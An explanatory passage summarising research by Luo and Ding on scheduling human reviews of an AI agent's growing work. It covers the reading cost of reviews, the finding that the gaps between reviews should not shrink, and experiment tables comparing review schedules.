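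Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, assume instead that the person reads the whole draft at every check. For the forty-hour task, suppose the code grows evenly and the person checks it every eight hours. The five checks cover 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the final code, which adds up to three times its length. Reading those 5,200 lines takes about 26 hours, compared with 8.6 hours for one reading at the end. An eighty-hour task checked at the same interval needs ten checks, which cover 5.5 times the final code. With a fixed interval, reading time therefore approaches quadratic growth as tasks get longer.

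Luo and Ding prove that if the number of checks is fixed, the gaps between them should never shrink as the work goes on. Early checks take little effort because the draft is short, and they guide all the agent's later work. Luo and Ding assume that the agent drifts further from the person's intentions the longer it works alone.

One experiment compared different schedules for three checks on ten tasks, in each of which an agent built a web page in ten steps. An AI model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the effort of a check was measured as the number of steps completed by then.

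| Steps after which the checks came | Reading cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

Checking after steps 1, 3 and 6 cost a third less than the nearly even schedule and gave about the same quality. Late checks cost the most and helped less than moderately early ones. In a similar experiment, the agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and three checks raised the score from 3.9 to about 5 whenever they happened. The schedules' scores were too close to rank, but the cheapest schedule cost less than a third as much as the most expensive.

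Early checks improve the work, but they don't replace the final decision to accept it. A person who stops checking after step 6 hasn't seen the last four steps, and Luo and Ding suggest reserving one check for the finished product. For the forty-hour task, that final check brings back the 8.6 hours of reading, although the agent should have made fewer mistakes by then. Both experiments used AI models in place of people, so they measured the effort of checking by length of text, not time.
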